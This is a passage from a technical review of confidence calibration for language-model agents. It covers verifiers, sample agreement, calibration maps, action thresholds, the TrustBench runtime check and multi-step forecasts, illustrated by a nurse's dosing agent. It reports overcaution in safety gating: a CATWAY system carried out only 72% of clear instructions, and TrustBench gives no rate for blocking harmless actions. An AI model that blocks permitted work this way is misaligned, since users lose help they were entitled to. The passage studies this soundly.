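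Checking individual facts doesn't always improve the final answer. On 52 further tasks, such as working out a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without the verifier and 80% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Of 205 verifier flags audited, 203 concerned claims that had no bearing on the answer. When the team added a program that recomputed the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%. For the nurse's agent, the equivalent would be to recalculate the dose from the child's weight, since every claim about the drug's name and side effects could pass a check while the dose was still wrong.

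The verifier is fairly cheap. For 6,336 answers, running the models cost about $26 without it and $46 with it. Sampling every answer eight times would cost $212.

### Agreement between samples as a label-free signal

Most questions have no database to consult, but software can still ask the model again and compare the answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used this to fit a calibration map without any correctness labels. Their target is self-consistency, the probability that an independent sample gives the same answer. Estimating it for one question takes many samples, but the method needs only two per question:

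1. The model answers each of several hundred questions twice.
2. A program records 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, along with a confidence score for the first answer, such as its average token probability.
3. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, from the confidence score to the rate of agreement.
4. In deployment, the model answers once, and the function turns its score into a confidence.

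A single 0 or 1 gives little information about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates their average self-consistency. If 200 answers have a token probability near 0.95 and the second answer matches the first for 140 of them, the map converts 0.95 to 0.70.

A variant first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal activations, then fits the step function to the small model's predictions. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and three sets of factual questions. To test distribution shift, they fitted the map on one group of languages or one dataset and applied it to another.

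| Confidence score | ECE, same data | AUROC, same data | ECE, new languages | ECE, new mathematics set | ECE, new factual set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.268 | 0.635 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Binary agreement, token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Binary agreement, learned score | 0.083 | 0.685 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
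| Agreement over 100 samples per answer | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

A map fitted with correctness labels reached an ECE of 0.051 on the same data, so the unlabelled method gets most of the possible improvement in calibration. It does much less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Taking 100 samples for each answer in deployment separates right answers from wrong ones far better, but few deployers would pay for that.

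The shift between the two mathematics datasets raised the token-probability version's ECE from 0.045 to 0.140, which is worse than the 0.101 measured with no correction. The same shift raised the learned score's ECE less, from 0.046 to 0.095.

Even without a shift, the method calibrates confidence to agreement, which may differ from correctness. Zollo and colleagues split the possible calibration error into two parts: the gap between confidence and agreement, and the gap between agreement and correctness. Adding unlabelled questions reduces only the first. If 140 of the 200 second answers match but only 110 of the first answers are right, the map will keep giving 0.70 where it should give 0.55.

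### When a model is consistently wrong

Checking whether a model's answers agree fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested four models on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36–0.54, which is near or below the 0.5 expected from chance.

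That drop follows almost directly from the definition, since these are the errors on which all samples agree. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As these models grow, an agreement check therefore misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model's majority answer is wrong when its repeated samples largely agree. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the GPT-4.1 results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and 36% of its majority answers at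 that level were wrong.

The 48% is a rough figure because participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some answer keys may be wrong. A smaller rerun with recorded versions again found more agreement from GPT-4.1 than from the mini model, at the same accuracy. In an exploratory test with 48 questions, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers. These error rates apply to very hard questions and would be lower on easy ones.

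Reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, with everything else unchanged. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a mathematics test. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A deployer therefore gets fewer errors with reasoning on, but comparing sampled answers is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

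Repeated errors also undermine majority voting. If 30% of a model's samples on a question are right and 50% share one wrong answer, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer. According to Althoubi, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for one model and 66% for another.

A second model may help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. The two results are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three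 wrong options. Still, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

Errors that look confident can still vary from sample to sample. Polat and colleagues expected models to repeat the same invented formula for rare compounds, but the samples mostly disagreed, which exposed 86% of the errors. A plausible explanation is that a model guesses differently each time when it has learned almost nothing about a compound, and repeats itself when it has learned something false. An outdated dose that still appears on many web pages is more likely to produce a repeated error.

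An agent that searches can also be consistently wrong even if its model has memorized nothing false. If every run opens the same misprinted guideline, the samples agree because they share a source. Rerunning only the final step, with the same page still in the agent's context, can't reveal the misprint. Each sample would have to start its own search, and even then most might end up on the same page.

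## Fitting a calibration map before deployment

An answer key can reveal errors that every sample repeats. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the key showed that a stated 0.9 should be read as 0.7. A calibration map makes this kind of correction for every confidence value the agent might give.

### The procedure

A hospital could prepare the nurse's agent as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble what nurses will ask, for example 300 dosing questions that pharmacists have already settled.
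2. Run the agent on all of them, with the same model, harness and confidence prompt that the hospital will use later.
3. Record the stated confidence for each answer, whether the answer was correct, and what kind of question it was.
4. Split the results into one part for fitting and another for testing. Near-duplicate questions should go into the same part, or the test will be too easy.
5. Fit the map on the first part.
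6. Apply the map to the second part. Compare its ECE and Brier score with those of the raw confidence and of a constant confidence equal to the agent's accuracy.
7. Freeze the map, and note the model version, harness and prompt that it belongs to.
8. In use, pass each new stated confidence through the frozen map and compare the result with thresholds for acting, asking a person or stopping.

Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. A deployer also has to assume that the data in real use come from that distribution, which is why the first two steps matter.

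If labels are scarce, a single split wastes many of them. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, use cross-fitting instead. They divide the answers into five parts, fit the map on four and apply it to the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every answer gets a corrected confidence from a map fitted without it. For deployment, they fit the final map on all the answers.

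### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start by converting the confidence c into log-odds, called a logit:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The logit is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit back into a probability. With ĉ for the corrected confidence, the two maps are

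temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

A temperature T above 1 moves every confidence toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. With T = 2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling adds the parameter b, which shifts all confidences up or down. In both cases, the usual fitting method picks the parameters with the lowest log loss on the labelled answers:

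log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln ĉ_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − ĉ_i)]

where y_i is the outcome, as in the Brier score. A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the software has to cap it first. Khan and Misri's code caps it at 0.9999.

Temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 0.5, because σ(0) = 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that if a model always states a confidence above 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling will exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy. Eight of the study's 22 model-dataset combinations came close to this limit. Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of a set of school science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

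Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose an agent gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels, from 0.5 to 0.9, and gets 8, 11, 10, 13 and 14 of them right. Accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and then falls to 0.50, so the method merges the confidence levels 0.6 and 0.7, where 21 of 40 answers are right, and gives both the value 0.525. The sequence is now 0.40, 0.525, 0.525, 0.65 and 0.70, which never decreases, so the merging stops. If the merged value had been below 0.40, the method would have added the lowest confidence level to the group too.

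The table compares this result with the best-fitting temperature and Platt maps for the same 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature (T = 2.75) | Platt (a = 0.54, b = −0.27) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.525 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

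With one bin per stated level, the ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.05 with temperature scaling, 0.04 with Platt scaling and 0.01 with isotonic regression. But these values were measured on the same answers used to fit the maps, and a flexible map also fits the noise in those answers. The numbers of correct answers at levels 0.6 and 0.7 differ by only one.

Khan and Misri measured this effect on Laya, a small model that picks from options its user supplies, such as categories of support ticket. They used 1,065 synthetic items labeled by another language model, and fitted separate maps for groups of questions with similar numbers of options. With isotonic regression, the average ECE over the groups was 0.000 on the items used for fitting and 0.074 on held-out items. With temperature scaling, it was 0.074 on the fitting items and 0.078 on held-out items.

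Isotonic regression has two other drawbacks. It gives some answers with different confidences, such as 0.6 and 0.7, the same corrected confidence, so a deployer can no longer tell them apart. In Shen's tests, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to five on average, while Platt scaling kept them all. It can also return a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 if all the answers in a small group happen to be wrong or right. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 items, every corrected confidence was 0 or 1. They suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98.

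Platt scaling is a reasonable default when only a few hundred labels are available. In nearly 2,000 experiments, *CalArena* (2026) found that maps of this logistic type consistently did best and that smooth maps beat binned ones. However, those experiments used tabular data and images. For models that revise computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found little difference between Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but found temperature scaling generally ineffective.

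A single map for every kind of task can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options. Using one temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. The hospital might therefore need one map for doses that the agent looks up and another for doses that it calculates, which would leave fewer labels for fitting each map.

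### How many labels a map needs

More flexible maps need more labels. In Khan and Misri's experiment, ten labelled items per group were enough for temperature scaling to lower the average group ECE from 0.143 to 0.089. Platt scaling needed about 20 items per group for a similar result, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 40 or more items per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling. With 320, the average group ECE was 0.046 for Platt scaling and 0.078 for temperature scaling.

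The number of labelled answers needed also depends on the agent's accuracy. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical questions. One of its confidence scores was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 50 labelled answers were enough to improve this score's calibration substantially on all three sets, but the hardest set, GSMHard, needed the fewest.

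Ma and colleagues explain that a random sample of easy questions contains few confident errors, so it gives little information about overconfidence. Llama was right on 82% of the questions in GSM8K and 35% of those in the harder GSMHard, so 50 random answers would include about nine errors on GSM8K and 32 on GSMHard. Qwen3-8B was right on 96% of GSM8K, so 50 of its answers would include only about two errors. A deployer with a very accurate agent should therefore count the errors in the sample as well as the labels. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more errors, but the deployer would then have to reweight the answers to keep the map from giving confidences that are too low.

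With the full calibration sets of 700 to 7,473 questions, isotonic regression lowered Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K and from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard. These are large improvements, but on GSM8K the corrected scores showed little improvement over a constant confidence. Llama's corrected scores had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.145 for using its test accuracy as the confidence for every answer. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 0.059 and 0.058, so the map did little more than replace a confidence near 1 with the model's average accuracy.

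Ma and colleagues also applied maps to a different dataset or model without refitting them. Each pair of numbers below gives the ECE with isotonic regression first and with temperature scaling second.

| Model and test questions | No map | Its own map | Map from the same model, other dataset | Map from the other model, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 / 0.080 | 0.355 / 0.379 | 0.624 / 0.824 |
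| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 / 0.091 | 0.413 / 0.539 | 0.095 / 0.304 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 / 0.044 | 0.304 / 0.051 | 0.062 / 0.062 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 / 0.131 | 0.264 / 0.244 | 0.113 / 0.295 |

Borrowed maps lowered the ECE on GSMHard in every case, but mostly because the ECE there was so high to begin with. On GSM8K they usually left it unchanged or made it much worse, since a map fitted on hard questions lowers confidence too far for easy ones. No borrowed map did as well as the target's own. The ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, so the temperature fitted on Qwen reduced nearly all of Llama's confidences to about 0. This temperature appears to act on the scores of all possible tokens, so the limit at 0.5 doesn't apply. A few dozen labels for the target model and task are therefore more useful than thousands for another model or task.

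### Thresholds for acting, asking and stopping

Once the model's confidence is corrected, the hospital can calculate its thresholds from the penalties for different mistakes. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. The table applies the penalties that *CATWAY* assigns to clear and unsafe instructions to right and wrong doses.

| Action | Cost if the dose is right | Cost if the dose is wrong |
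|---|---|---|
| Act on the dose | 0 | 20 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 1 | 2 |
| Stop | 4 | 0 |

If the dose is right with probability p, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for acting, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for stopping. Acting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 18/19, or about 0.95, and stopping has the lowest when p is below 0.4. Between these thresholds, the agent should ask. None of the maps in the earlier example gives a confidence above 0.71, so an agent with those results should never act alone under these losses. If the losses change, the hospital can recalculate the thresholds without collecting new labels or refitting the map.

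Derner's system estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, using ten sampled answers and three scores from the model. Derner fitted the system on 432 labelled household instructions, then tested it unchanged with three small models, each with and without reasoning. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six configurations.

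But the system was also more cautious. On the household test, it carried out 72% of the clear instructions, while models that simply chose between executing, asking and refusing carried out 92%. Those models executed only one unsafe instruction in total, so the system's lower average cost (0.28 against 0.83) came almost entirely from avoiding other mistakes. Derner accessed the models through names that don't specify a dated version, so a provider could change the model while the frozen calibration map stayed the same.

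A deployer can also choose a confidence threshold that limits the error rate. Khan and Misri chose the lowest threshold that kept errors among accepted answers at or below 10% in the fitting data. On held-out data, a single threshold on Laya's raw confidence accepted 6.9% of answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. After a separate temperature correction for each group, a single threshold accepted 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the raw confidence did almost as well, accepting 45.4% with 10.3% wrong, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. The single threshold on corrected confidence slightly exceeded the 10% limit in all ten splits of the data.

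Shen's method protects against such misses by accepting a threshold only if a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the limit. This takes more labels than fitting a map. To show that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a deployer needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. If the deployer chooses among 20 thresholds, the number rises to 117, because trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. With 200 labelled questions per dataset, Shen found an acceptable threshold for only three of the 22 combinations at an error limit of 20%, and for none at 10%. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the labelled ones.

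### TrustBench: a benchmark that feeds a runtime check

TrustBench combines a calibration map fitted on benchmarks with checks that run before an agent acts. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, March 2026) describes its two modes.

In benchmarking mode, the system evaluates an agent on eight dimensions: accuracy against reference answers, factual consistency, citation integrity, calibration, robustness, fairness, timeliness and safety. It also records the agent's stated confidence. A model judge rates each output for correctness, informativeness and consistency. Isotonic regression then maps the stated confidence to the judge's scores. Each agent, domain and family of metrics has a separate map because an agent may, for example, be well calibrated on facts but overconfident about its citations.

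In verification mode, the system intercepts an action after the agent has formulated it and before it takes effect. The software passes the stated confidence through the frozen map and applies runtime checks for valid citations, current information and safety. It then computes

trust score = 0.3 × calibrated confidence + 0.7 × runtime checks

Depending on the score, the system allows the action, warns about it or blocks it. Plug-ins adapt the checks to a domain. The healthcare plug-in requires evidence from trusted medical sources, such as the PubMed database, and can limit the age of clinical guidelines. Each domain also has its own fine-tuned safety classifier, according to a poster by Sharma and colleagues.

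Suppose the nurse's agent has a calibrated confidence of 0.7 in a dose and the checks give 0.9. The trust score is 0.21 + 0.63 = 0.84. If the calibrated confidence were 0.3, the score would still be 0.72. Raising the calibrated confidence from 0 to 1 adds only 0.3 to the score.

The score of 0.84 also doesn't mean an 84% chance that the dose is right, because a sum with hand-set weights generally isn't calibrated, even if the confidence part is. To turn the sum into a probability, the developers would have to fit another map from the combined score to outcomes. Derner avoids this problem by fitting the weights of all the signals on labelled cases.

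#### The reported results

The tests used five models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 mini, and three datasets: MedQA for medicine, FinQA for finance and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues report an 87% reduction in harmful actions, leaving 10–13% of the original number. Calibrated confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. The median check took less than 200 milliseconds.

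When the team used a plug-in outside its domain, harm rose by 25–35% compared with use inside it. If 13% of harmful actions get through in the right domain, about 16–18% would get through in the wrong one, so the system would still stop more than 80%. According to the abstract, domain plug-ins also achieved "35% greater harm reduction" than generic verification. Taken literally, this means generic verification would stop about 64% of harmful actions, well below a plug-in for the wrong domain. That would be odd, and the two statements may describe the same measurement in different ways.

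#### Labels from a small judge

The maps can be only as accurate as their labels, which came from a judge model with 8 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues call it Llama 3.2 8B, but Meta did not release that size in version 3.2. They say the judge's scores do not rely on reference answers, but all three datasets have answer keys, so the team could have fitted the maps to actual correctness.

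Small judges can be very unreliable without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a judge of numerical answers about solar cells. Without a key, the model accepted 58% of the wrong answers and rated 62.1% of all answers correct, when only about 20% were. With a key, it accepted 17% of the wrong answers.

Those figures imply that the judge also rejected about 22% of the right answers when it had no answer key. If its error rates were the same at every confidence level, it would mark 62% of answers correct at a level where 20% are correct, and 76% at a level where 90% are. A map fitted to such labels would be nearly flat and would raise confidence most for the answers least likely to be correct. TrustBench used a different judge on other questions, so the size of the error may differ.

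Repeating an automated judge's evaluations wouldn't show whether its scores are accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters gave identical scores in 97.3% of repeated evaluations. Its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.59 for factual knowledge, but only 0.08 for reasoning and 0.03 for mathematics. Such a judge would be weakest on tasks like FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports. The TrustBench paper reports no comparison between its judge and human graders. Such comparisons are rare in studies of uncertainty measures, according to the review in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026).

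#### What the harm test measures

The datasets consist of questions, so an "action" is essentially an answer. No agent ordered a drug, moved money or had to recover from a failed step. Sharma and colleagues define harm as an unsafe or unsupported dose in MedQA, a transaction that breaks financial rules in FinQA, and a false or unsupported statement in TruthfulQA. These definitions may account for part of the 87%, since a check for missing sources will catch answers that count as harmful because they lack support.

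The test also starts from actions that the team had already identified as harmful, so the 87% is the system's recall. A system that blocked everything would score 100%. To judge whether TrustBench is usable, a deployer also needs to know how often it blocks harmless actions. The paper calls these false blocks "minimal" and task completion high, but gives no figure for either.

The share of harmless actions that the system blocks is missing, and it could change the conclusion. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are harmful and the system stops 87% of them. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless actions, about 82% of its blocks are justified. If it blocks 20% of the harmless actions, only about 19% of its blocks are justified. Derner's finding that 72% of clear instructions were carried out is the kind of information missing here.

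There is even less evidence on calibration. The paper plots average confidence against the judge's average correctness score for each model and dataset, and some of the models are clearly overconfident. But it gives no calibration error before or after fitting and doesn't describe separate data for fitting and testing. The weak result for confidence alone therefore has several possible explanations. The maps may have been poor because of the judge. The maps may have been good, but the models' confidence may not have distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, which no increasing map can fix. Or the threshold may have been too low to stop much. The poster confusingly credits calibration with a 10–13% improvement on large models, the same range that the paper gives for the harmful actions that remain.

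TrustBench shows that a system can combine a fitted map with checks on sources, dates and safety quickly enough to run before each action. The combination stopped far more of a set of known harmful answers than calibrated confidence alone did. Some of that advantage may come from stricter blocking, but the result fits Shen's finding that the stated confidence of small models separates right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.66. The rise in harm outside a plug-in's domain also supports preparing the system separately for each domain. How much of the rise is due to the calibration map is unknown, because the rules and the safety classifier changed along with it. A hospital considering such a system would need to test it on a mixture of right and wrong doses labelled by pharmacists.

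## Confidence in tasks of many steps

Suppose the nurse asks the agent to prepare a child's whole discharge prescription instead of a single dose. The agent has to complete ten steps, including reading the weight and allergies from the record, finding the current guideline, calculating the dose and checking for interactions. An error in any step makes the prescription wrong. A calibration map fitted on single answers can correct the agent's confidence in each step, but the nurse needs to know the chance that all ten are right.

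### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence at every step, and each step is right in 95 of 100 runs. Its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the number of correct prescriptions depends on how the errors are distributed across the runs.

| Where the errors fall | Runs with an error, out of 100 | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | about 40 | 60% (0.95^10) |
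| In the same five runs at every step | 5 | 95% |
| In a different five runs at each step | 50 | 50% |

Errors fall in the same runs if, for example, the agent sometimes opens the wrong child's record and then gets every later step wrong too. They fall in different runs if each difficult case is difficult in only one respect, such as an unusual weight or a rare allergy. The results for any single step can be the same in both of these cases and when errors are independent, so a calibration map fitted to single steps cannot be used to distinguish the three.

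Discussions of long tasks often assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. *PARC* (2025), which presents a coding agent, notes that a 99% success rate per step leaves only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Without the independence assumption, the chance of completing all 100 steps could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

### Multiplying step confidences

Lin and colleagues use two steps and one fair coin to prove that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a constant confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, but the product, 0.25, is wrong for both tasks.

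Multiplication is exact only when each factor takes the earlier steps into account:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × …

A confidence calibrated over all runs generally isn't such a conditional probability. The formula also applies only to tasks in which every step must be right the first time, whereas an agent that misreads the child's weight can still succeed if it notices and reads it again.

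Errors cluster in practice. Lin and colleagues ran an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it does chores through text commands, and used a planning program to judge each step. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the steps, which assumes that errors are independent, underestimated the chance of avoiding errors. It gave 0.49 for the first 20 steps, compared with an actual chance of 0.62, and 0.14 for 50 steps, compared with 0.27.

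Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences usually overestimates its chance of success, because the agent is overconfident at each step. In a companion experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions. The product of its stated confidences averaged between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the condition, but it got only 29–42% of the chains entirely right. For mathematics questions answered in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.84, the product of the true accuracies was 0.37, and the actual success rate was 0.42. Overconfidence at each step therefore raised the estimate by 0.47, while assuming that the steps were independent lowered it by only 0.05.

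A logistic regression fitted to the outcomes of whole chains lowered the ECE for these chains from 0.42 to 0.15. Its inputs were summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum. To fit such a regression, the hospital would need pharmacists to mark whole prescriptions as well as single steps.

### Calibration error along a trajectory

An agent can also give a forecast at every step, meaning its stated confidence that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues score these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE):

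TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success_b − forecast_b|

Here n is the number of forecasts from all checkpoints in all runs, n_b is the number in bin b, success_b is the share of those forecasts whose run succeeded, and forecast_b is the average forecast in the bin. The formula is the ordinary ECE applied to forecasts. If every step is a checkpoint, a run with 30 steps contributes 30 forecasts, all compared with the same final outcome.

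Pooling the steps can hide errors, because underconfidence at early steps and overconfidence at late steps can cancel within a bin. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap for each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B had at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The TC-ECE was 0.125. The table gives forecasts and success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points, all rounded. The "gap after the map" is the gap that remains after applying an isotonic regression fitted to the forecasts from all steps together.

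| Step | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap after the map | Runs reaching the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 | 300 |
| 2 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 | 299 |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 | 256 |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 | 55 |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 | 29 |
| 6 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 | 15 |

The gap averages only about 1 percentage point over all 954 forecasts, so the agent looks almost unbiased. The map lowers the TC-ECE to an apparently excellent 0.028 but leaves the agent as overconfident as before from step four on. Few runs last that long, so they barely affect the total, but they are the runs in which a nurse would most need a warning.

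The late overconfidence appeared with all four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice as high. The other two models worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were too high by 0.42 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.83. At those steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its next action was too low by 0.31, so a map that raised its step confidence to correct this would make its forecasts worse.

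#### A baseline that sees only the step number

Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

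The step-number baseline has an unfair advantage in calibration, because it was fitted to outcomes and the raw forecasts were not. That advantage less easily explains why it also ranked runs better in ALFWorld. Successful runs there finish early and failing ones continue toward the step limit, so a high step number suggests failure, which the models' forecasts largely did not reflect. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen could be due to chance. Gemini's runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, close to chance, and Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than that. Whether a forecast adds information beyond the step number therefore depends on the model and the task.

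Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its higher forecasts tended to go with failure. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it replaced nearly all the forecasts with a constant of about 0.11. This brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 and the AUROC to 0.498, so the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but didn't help predict which runs would fail. Platt scaling with a negative slope could reverse the order and reach an AUROC of about 0.71, but a deployer would be relying on a quirk of one model in one environment.

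A warning also has to come early. When Qwen3.5-9B made errors in a run, the first error came about a third of the way through, at a step where the model stated 86% confidence in its action. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error, yet only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo its errors.

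### When a forecast becomes useful

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how early an agent's confidence predicts failure. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters worked on two sets of web-research questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, stating their confidence at every step. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any signal based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

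The models were badly overconfident throughout. Their stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through the runs and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both values equal the difference between average confidence and success rate, which implies overconfidence at practically every confidence level. A fitted map from stated confidence to success rate could correct much of this at the final step, where confidence already does well at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

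Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which the agent changes its search direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs switched at least once, with 8.5 switches on average. An agent's confidence in a lead it later drops has little to do with its final answer. Consistent with this, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to 0.3–0.5 within five steps after it. Restarting a finished run that had low confidence also gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps.

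These results are compatible with the overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found late in runs. Most runs that reach step 40 are in trouble, whereas the final steps in Li and colleagues' data include those of runs that succeeded quickly.

Early confidence may be more useful in coding, where each command changes files and makes it harder to start over. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66–0.78 at the halfway point for three models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, got weaker results on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using a second agent running on the same model to judge the work in progress. The AUROC at the halfway point was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58%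 a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

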